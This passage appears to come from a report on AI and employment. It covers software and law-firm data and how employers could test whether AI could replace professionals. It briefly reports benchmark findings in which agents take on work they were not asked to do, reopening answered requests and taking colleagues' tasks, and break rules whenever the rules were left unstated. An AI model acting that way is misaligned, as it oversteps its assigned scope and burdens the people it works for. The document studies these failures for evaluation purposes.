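| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. With equal weights, the output of one step would be

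*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3),

where *A* is what arrives from the previous step and *H* is the human effort spent on it. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.25). The equal weights are only for illustration.

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises *Y* by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Unlimited code would raise it hardly any further, because people still have to deal with the code. After another step of the same kind, the 26% gain shrinks to about 10%. More of the gain remains if AI also helps with the later steps or if the employer puts more people on them.

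Counting releases may exaggerate the loss, since one release can contain a single repair or a hundred new features. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

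One software firm, whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI, kept more of the gain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of its developers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also got larger, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed stayed about the same.

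AI accounted for only part of the doubling. The main estimate, based on comparing developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month, was a gain of 46%. The firm also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviews covered 84%, up from about 19%. The company kept review from becoming a bottleneck by giving much of it to machines and doing the rest less thoroughly.

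This may have been sensible, since the stable rate of reversals suggests that the missing reviews hadn't been catching many serious mistakes, or that automated review caught them instead. But people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and some software faults take years to appear. Other organizations have made a similar change. In a sample of 224, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

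### What employment figures can show

Employment figures can't show whether AI could do a job. The theory predicts stable employment for strong bundles, but slow adoption, growing demand and legal barriers would look the same in payroll data. All four are probably present in radiology.

Falling junior hiring is just as ambiguous. It could mean that junior jobs are weak bundles whose routine tasks employers can easily hand to AI, or that firms have stopped recruiting because the economy is weak, since leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing someone. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have produced. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

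The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest. Most of the available data also reflect what employers did with older models, so they can't show how employers will use newer ones.

The forecast that good image analysis would soon make radiologists unnecessary was wrong, at least over ten years. The losses among freelance writers show that AI can take paid work even when it is far from able to do everything a writer does. A general collapse of occupations exposed to AI would have affected both young and experienced workers, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

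### Where experienced professionals come from

A fall in junior hiring could reduce the supply of professional judgment long before it reduces the number of professionals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses more easily than it replaces tacit knowledge. If so, employers' demand for experienced people will rise and their demand for beginners will fall, even though every experienced professional starts as a beginner.

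Suppose a group of law firms employs 100 senior lawyers. Five leave each year, and five juniors who have finished six years of training replace them. If the firms cut their junior intake by a fifth, the number of seniors stays at 100 for six years because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After that, only four juniors a year replace the five departing seniors, and ten years later the firms have 90 senior lawyers. The payroll data would show little sign of the shortage for most of a decade after the cut that caused it.

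A law firm pays for a junior's training and mistakes, but a competitor can hire the lawyer afterward. Routine work used to cover part of this cost. When AI does that work, each firm has less reason to train juniors, even if every firm would benefit from having more experienced lawyers later.

The shortage isn't inevitable. AI may let firms manage with fewer senior people, and it can teach beginners, as it did in customer support. But juniors who are hired may have fewer chances to learn from colleagues. Developers pass on what they know partly through code review, and at the firm that He and colleagues studied, a much smaller share of code received a written comment from a person.

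Medicine is partly protected because doctors have to complete supervised training to get a license, and US public funds help pay for it. Hospitals therefore continued to train radiologists after Hinton's forecast. Most software companies and law firms get no such subsidy, so whether they train beginners depends much more on how useful beginners are right away.

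## How an evaluation could test for replacement

An employer that wants to know in advance whether AI could take over a job cannot wait for employment records, so it needs a test designed for that question. Single-task tests leave out handovers, missing facts, other people's mistakes, limits on authority and the consequences of rare errors, all of which an employer can measure.

### What a score can support

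Construct validity depends on both the test and the claim it is used to support. A score can be good evidence that a model drafts clauses well but poor evidence that it can do a contract lawyer's job. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes content validity from predictive validity. Content validity is whether a test covers everything it is supposed to measure or only the easy part, and predictive validity is whether the score predicts performance in real use.

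*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published independently, so current practice may be better. One recommendation is to measure the parts of a complex ability separately. For a job, this means separate scores for drafting, asking questions, catching errors and referring cases.

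*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for each test. It states what kind of work the test represents, under what conditions, what the next person needs from the finished work, and which parts of it the score checks. In one programming task, an AI must upload a list of users. The researchers altered a correct program so that it uploaded invented users, only the first user, or scrambled email addresses, and each version passed all six of the task's checks. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a program could corrupt the data and still pass.

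Hua and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" because the task explicitly required the right data. They contrast it with a GDPval task to create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. A real agency would also have to approve the tool and keep records of its use, but OpenAI never claimed to test that. The score can still be correct, but this "scope boundary" means it can't support a claim about replacing the grant manager.

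The human baseline needs the same care. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that among 101 papers on tests of image understanding, 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI with experts at designing research experiments, has an unusually strong baseline. Its 24 experts each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the field beforehand. People and models had the same time and computing budgets, and the baseline used the best of at least two human attempts at each task.

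The best baseline for testing whether AI could replace professionals is the people who hold the post now, working with their usual colleagues and records. Equally skilled outsiders would do worse because they don't know those colleagues and records.

### Sample the whole week

An employer can find out what a job consists of by messaging staff at random moments over a few weeks and asking what they are doing, who requested it and what they need from others. If 55 of 100 answers are "reviewing a contract", review takes up 55% of their time, give or take ten percentage points. Some other answers will describe work nobody wrote down, such as calming a client or noticing that two colleagues are doing the same thing.

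Most test designers choose tasks differently. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected duties that workers said they would like AI to take over, and gave agents cluttered, sometimes contradictory files. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding useful tools, but it leaves out the work people would rather keep. The paper also points out that GDPval's example for reporters, editing an article, starts after someone has collected the sources.

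The sample shows which tasks belong to the job, but not how hard it would be to split them up. An employer can measure that before buying any AI by giving one of the tasks to another professional. Suppose one lawyer can review a contract and advise the client in ten hours, while two lawyers who divide the work need 11.5. Splitting the job adds 1.5 hours per contract, and the adviser may make mistakes because they didn't read the contract closely. Economists who call a job a weak or strong bundle don't have this kind of measurement. Once the AI is in use, the employer can count how often someone has to supply it with a fact or explain its output to a colleague, and how long each handover takes.

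The employer should also count the AI's unnecessary work. In AutoBuddy, the simulated workplace where agents find their own tasks, Chen and colleagues examined 1,663 cases of agents taking on work they should have left alone. In 60% of these, the agent reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a colleague's request. Two models reopened dozens of requests per run and still got high scores, because the redundant work didn't affect the graded tasks, but in an office someone would have to sort out the confusion.

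### Withhold facts

Testers can measure how AI handles missing information by giving it the same task with and without a particular fact. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. It tested five models in four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

| What the request left out | Agent finished the task | Agent finished it and followed the rules |
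|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0% |

When the rules were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke at least one rule every time. A test that measured only completion would not have detected these violations.

Given incomplete requests, some of them ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. The model alone doesn't determine whether the system asks, so an employer has to test the whole system it plans to use. The agents got no replies, but Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the rules were missing, success would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them.

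The zero may be unfair to the agents, since nobody can follow a rule they have no reason to suspect exists. Testers can give professionals the same incomplete request, and penalize the AI for missing an unstated rule only if competent professionals usually ask about it.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve an agent's results. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) describes an agent that asked simulated users which year's data they wanted. They said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and the agent failed a task that it passed when it didn't ask. Of the models tested, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of the information tasks.

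It therefore matters which facts are missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) separates missing facts that make the AI fail, those that lead it to produce something valid but unintended, and those that do no harm. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between facts an agent can infer from a user's history and facts only the user can supply, and the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the second kind. A good score would combine the share of important facts the AI asks for with the number of questions a busy colleague would find unnecessary.

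### Plant mistakes

Clients and colleagues also supply wrong facts. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI on 130 healthcare and finance tasks in which the agent may have to notice that a request rests on a false premise. The best of 30 model configurations passed 24.7% of the healthcare attempts and 23.9% of the finance attempts. In some cases, agents accepted a diagnosis that the patient's record contradicted. An employer would have to give its professionals the same requests to find out whether they catch more of the false premises.

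Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted errors in more than 7,500 contracts, for example by removing a necessary term or making two clauses contradict each other. They tested models that are now old, but the results show how easy it is to misread a detection score. On one set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered versions, but about half of everything it flagged was unaltered. A program that flagged every contract would have done about as well. Testers need to include sound contracts and count the false alarms.

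Evaluations can also include sound work that someone wrongly criticizes. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user accuses an agent of a mistake it didn't make and asks for a "correction" that would do damage. The agent can't check the fact that would settle the matter, but its files contain weaker evidence that the user is wrong. A lawyer is in a similar position when a client insists on deleting a clause that protects the client.

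To find out what would be lost if a professional left, the employer has to give the existing team and its proposed replacement the same work, containing the same planted mistakes. It should record which mistakes each one misses as well as how many, because a weaker checker can still be useful if it catches what others miss, as when two radiologists read the same scan.

### Score what the AI leaves to others

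Most tests penalize an AI for stopping when it should. Suppose one AI reviews 100 contracts and gets 90 right. Another refers 20 of them to a lawyer and gets 78 of the remaining 80 right. On a conventional test, the first scores 90% and the second 78%. But the first AI sends clients ten bad reviews and the second only two. If the lawyer gets the referred contracts right, the 20 referrals prevent eight bad reviews. The second AI is then the better choice whenever a bad review costs more than 2.5 times as much as a referral.

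A test should therefore accept "refer this to someone else" as an answer, but penalize it. It should also include cases where a referral would waste a lawyer's time, because otherwise an AI that refers everything will look perfect.

An evaluation could also test whether an agent keeps promises and secrets. Barres and colleagues suggest judging the quality of an agent's output separately from its conduct, such as whether it respects confidentiality and other people's right to decide. In CoworkerBench, 28.6% of the checks are for things the agent must not do. Where actions take effect immediately, the employer should look at pass^k, the share of tasks the agent gets right in all k attempts.

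### A cost rule

*Position* (2026), which calls for tests of an occupation's whole workflows, recommends reporting quality, types of error, the oversight required and cost, in addition to completion rates. An employer can combine these in a single calculation. If AI does the work first and a professional reviews it, the expected cost of each piece of work is

*a* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H* + *m* × *L*,

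where *a* is the cost of the AI, *R* the cost of review, including handovers, *p* the share of its work that the reviewer accepts, and *H* the cost of having a professional do the work instead. The last term covers liability. *L* is the loss from a serious error, and *m* is the extra chance that one slips through, compared with a professional doing the work alone.

Suppose a lawyer charges $700 to review a contract. An AI review costs $10, checking it costs $180, and the lawyer accepts 70% of the AI's reviews and redoes the rest. These costs add up to 10 + 180 + 0.3 × 700 = $400, a saving of $300. But if using the AI lets through an extra serious error in 0.5% of contracts, and each error costs $100,000, that adds $500 and brings the total to $900. The AI saves money only if *m*, the rate of extra serious errors, is below 300/100,000, or 0.3%. If the AI catches errors that lawyers miss, *m*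 is negative and the firm saves more than $300.

Some errors cost much more than $100,000. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite the US case *Perini v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which leaving one waiver out of a contract led to a $14.5 million liability, more than twenty times the contract's fee. With a loss that large, an extra error in one contract out of about 48,000 would cancel the saving. An employer should therefore estimate the loss from each type of error separately. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million each add $50 to the expected cost of a contract, but the larger error is so rare that a count of errors would almost never include it. If an insurer covers the AI, the premium gives an outside estimate of the expected loss.

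Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval, without the last term. An average task cost $361 when a professional did it, and reviewing the AI's version cost $86. GPT-5's version beat the expert's 39% of the time, and the researchers assumed the professional would redo the rest. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional if nobody checked its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper with review and rework. The older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have made the work more expensive. At these costs, AI has to produce acceptable work about 24% of the time for the savings to cover the review.

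GPT-5's saving comes to about $54 per task. If a serious error costs $100,000, one extra error in about 1,850 tasks would cancel it.

In other ways, the GDPval calculation is unfavorable to AI. An employer would often accept work slightly worse than an expert's, or fix a draft instead of starting over, and professionals' work needs review too. But GDPval's graders could compare the AI's version with the expert's. A reviewer at work usually sees only the AI's version, which makes a missing clause harder to notice.

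### A trial at a law firm

Suppose a team of ten lawyers reviews 1,500 commercial contracts a year. Each review takes seven hours at $100 an hour, which gives the $700 in the example. Random sampling of their week shows that they spend 60% of their time on reviews and the rest on negotiating, advising clients and helping colleagues.

A law firm could start with a single-task test. It would take 200 past contracts, plant serious problems in half of them, and ask the AI and lawyers who haven't seen the contracts to review them using the client's instructions. Other lawyers would grade the reviews without knowing who wrote them. The firm would then repeat the test with some of the instructions missing or wrong, and with some decisions that the client or a partner should make.

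If the AI does well, the firm can move on to shadow running. For three months, the AI receives every new contract and message at the same time as the responsible lawyer and writes its own review, but nobody acts on that review. The AI has to finish before the lawyer's answer reaches the file. Separate reviewers then check the AI's work, which gives the firm realistic estimates of *R* and *p*.

In a shadow run, the negotiation is based on the lawyer's review, so the firm won't learn how the other side would have responded to the AI's changes. Courts have the same problem when they jail a defendant, because they don't learn whether that person would have come back for trial. The AI also can't question the client directly, so someone has to answer on the client's behalf or record the question.

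The firm can then estimate how many lawyers it would need. In the example, using the AI and reviewing its work takes 1.8 hours of a lawyer's time per contract. A lawyer also has to redo the review for 30% of contracts, at seven hours each, which brings the average to 3.9 hours. That is 44% less time on reviews. But reviews take up only 60% of the week, so the team's total work falls by about 27%, and the firm would still need the equivalent of 7.3 lawyers.

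A staffing trial could test this by reducing a team to eight lawyers. Ideally, the firm would have several such teams and randomly choose which to reduce first, so that the others serve as a comparison. It should assign whole teams instead of individual contracts, because otherwise the same lawyers would handle contracts in both groups. The lawyers who leave a team can do other work during the trial and return if it goes badly.

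Over at least a year, the firm would track costs, turnaround times, complaints, reopened contracts, and disputes. It would also track overtime and the hours that people outside the team spend on work the missing lawyers used to do. If the remaining eight lawyers work every evening, the results reflect their extra hours more than the AI's ability. The firm would keep planting errors throughout, because reviewers may check less carefully as they get used to the AI.

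| Stage | Claim a good result would support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task test | The AI reviews this type of contract as well as the firm's lawyers when it has the right instructions | Whether it can cope without them |
| Test with missing facts, planted mistakes and limits on authority | It usually asks, objects and refers when a good lawyer would | Whether the firm's real work is similar |
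| Shadow running | It could produce acceptable reviews of the contracts the firm receives, at a known cost of checking | What happens when people act on its work |
| Trial with fewer staff | Eight lawyers with AI can do the work of ten at this firm | Rare or delayed losses, and whether other firms would get the same result |

Even the last claim is only that the firm would need fewer lawyers, not that it could do without them. To show that the AI can work alone, the firm would have to let it do so, perhaps starting with low-value confidentiality agreements where a mistake would do little harm.

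### Practical objections

Such a trial is expensive, but so is a wrong decision. If the AI saves the firm $300 on each of 1,500 contracts a year, the firm saves $450,000 a year, so a $150,000 trial would pay for itself in four months. A small practice can't afford this and would have to rely on trials run by larger firms or professional bodies.

AI can also make some tests cheaper to produce. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model write practical exams, answer keys and scoring programs, which testers can replace as technology changes. But of 2,058 core tasks in management, business and computing occupations, only 149 (7%) were suitable for a text-only exam without other tools. These exams mostly measure what single-task tests already measure.

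Privacy limits who can run a realistic test. Clients may not want an AI company to see their contracts, and staff may reasonably object to their employer logging how they spend their week. A firm can run the model on systems it controls, ask clients for permission, and record only the type of work a person is doing. It could publish the results without the documents. Outsiders would find these results harder to verify, which is a good reason to have an independent auditor work inside the firm.

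By the end of a year-long trial, the model may be several versions out of date. But many of the firm's measurements concern the work rather than the model, including the cost of a lawyer's review, the number of handovers, how often contracts contain serious problems and what those problems cost. The firm can reuse these figures and, for each new model, repeat only the planted-error test and a short period of shadow running. A new model with better general scores isn't necessarily safer, since it may fail on contracts that reviewers haven't learned to watch for.

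Rare errors are the hardest to measure. Suppose 2% of contracts contain a serious problem. A lawyer working alone misses 10% of these problems, and the AI with its reviewer misses 20%. The extra risk *m* is then 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.2%, which is low enough for the AI to save money in the earlier example. The firm would need about 12,000 ordinary contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which would take its team 16 years. If it planted a serious problem in every test contract, it would need only about 200 in each group.

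This shortcut works only if the planted problems are about as hard to find as real ones. The firm also has to estimate the 2% from past claims and audits, and separately count any problems that the AI introduces into sound contracts. No single firm can reliably estimate the rate of catastrophic errors that happen once in 50,000 contracts, so firms or their insurers would have to pool their records.

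Finally, a test becomes less informative once developers train models on it. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they keep the methods that raise the score. They recommend holding some test items back. Shadow running is well protected because developers can't train on next month's contracts. Planted errors are more vulnerable, because if the missing clause is always a limit on liability, a model can learn to look for that one clause. The firm should therefore keep changing the errors and base them on its own near misses. Training a model to ask about missing facts or refer difficult cases is legitimate, as long as the model also does so on contracts unlike the ones in the test.
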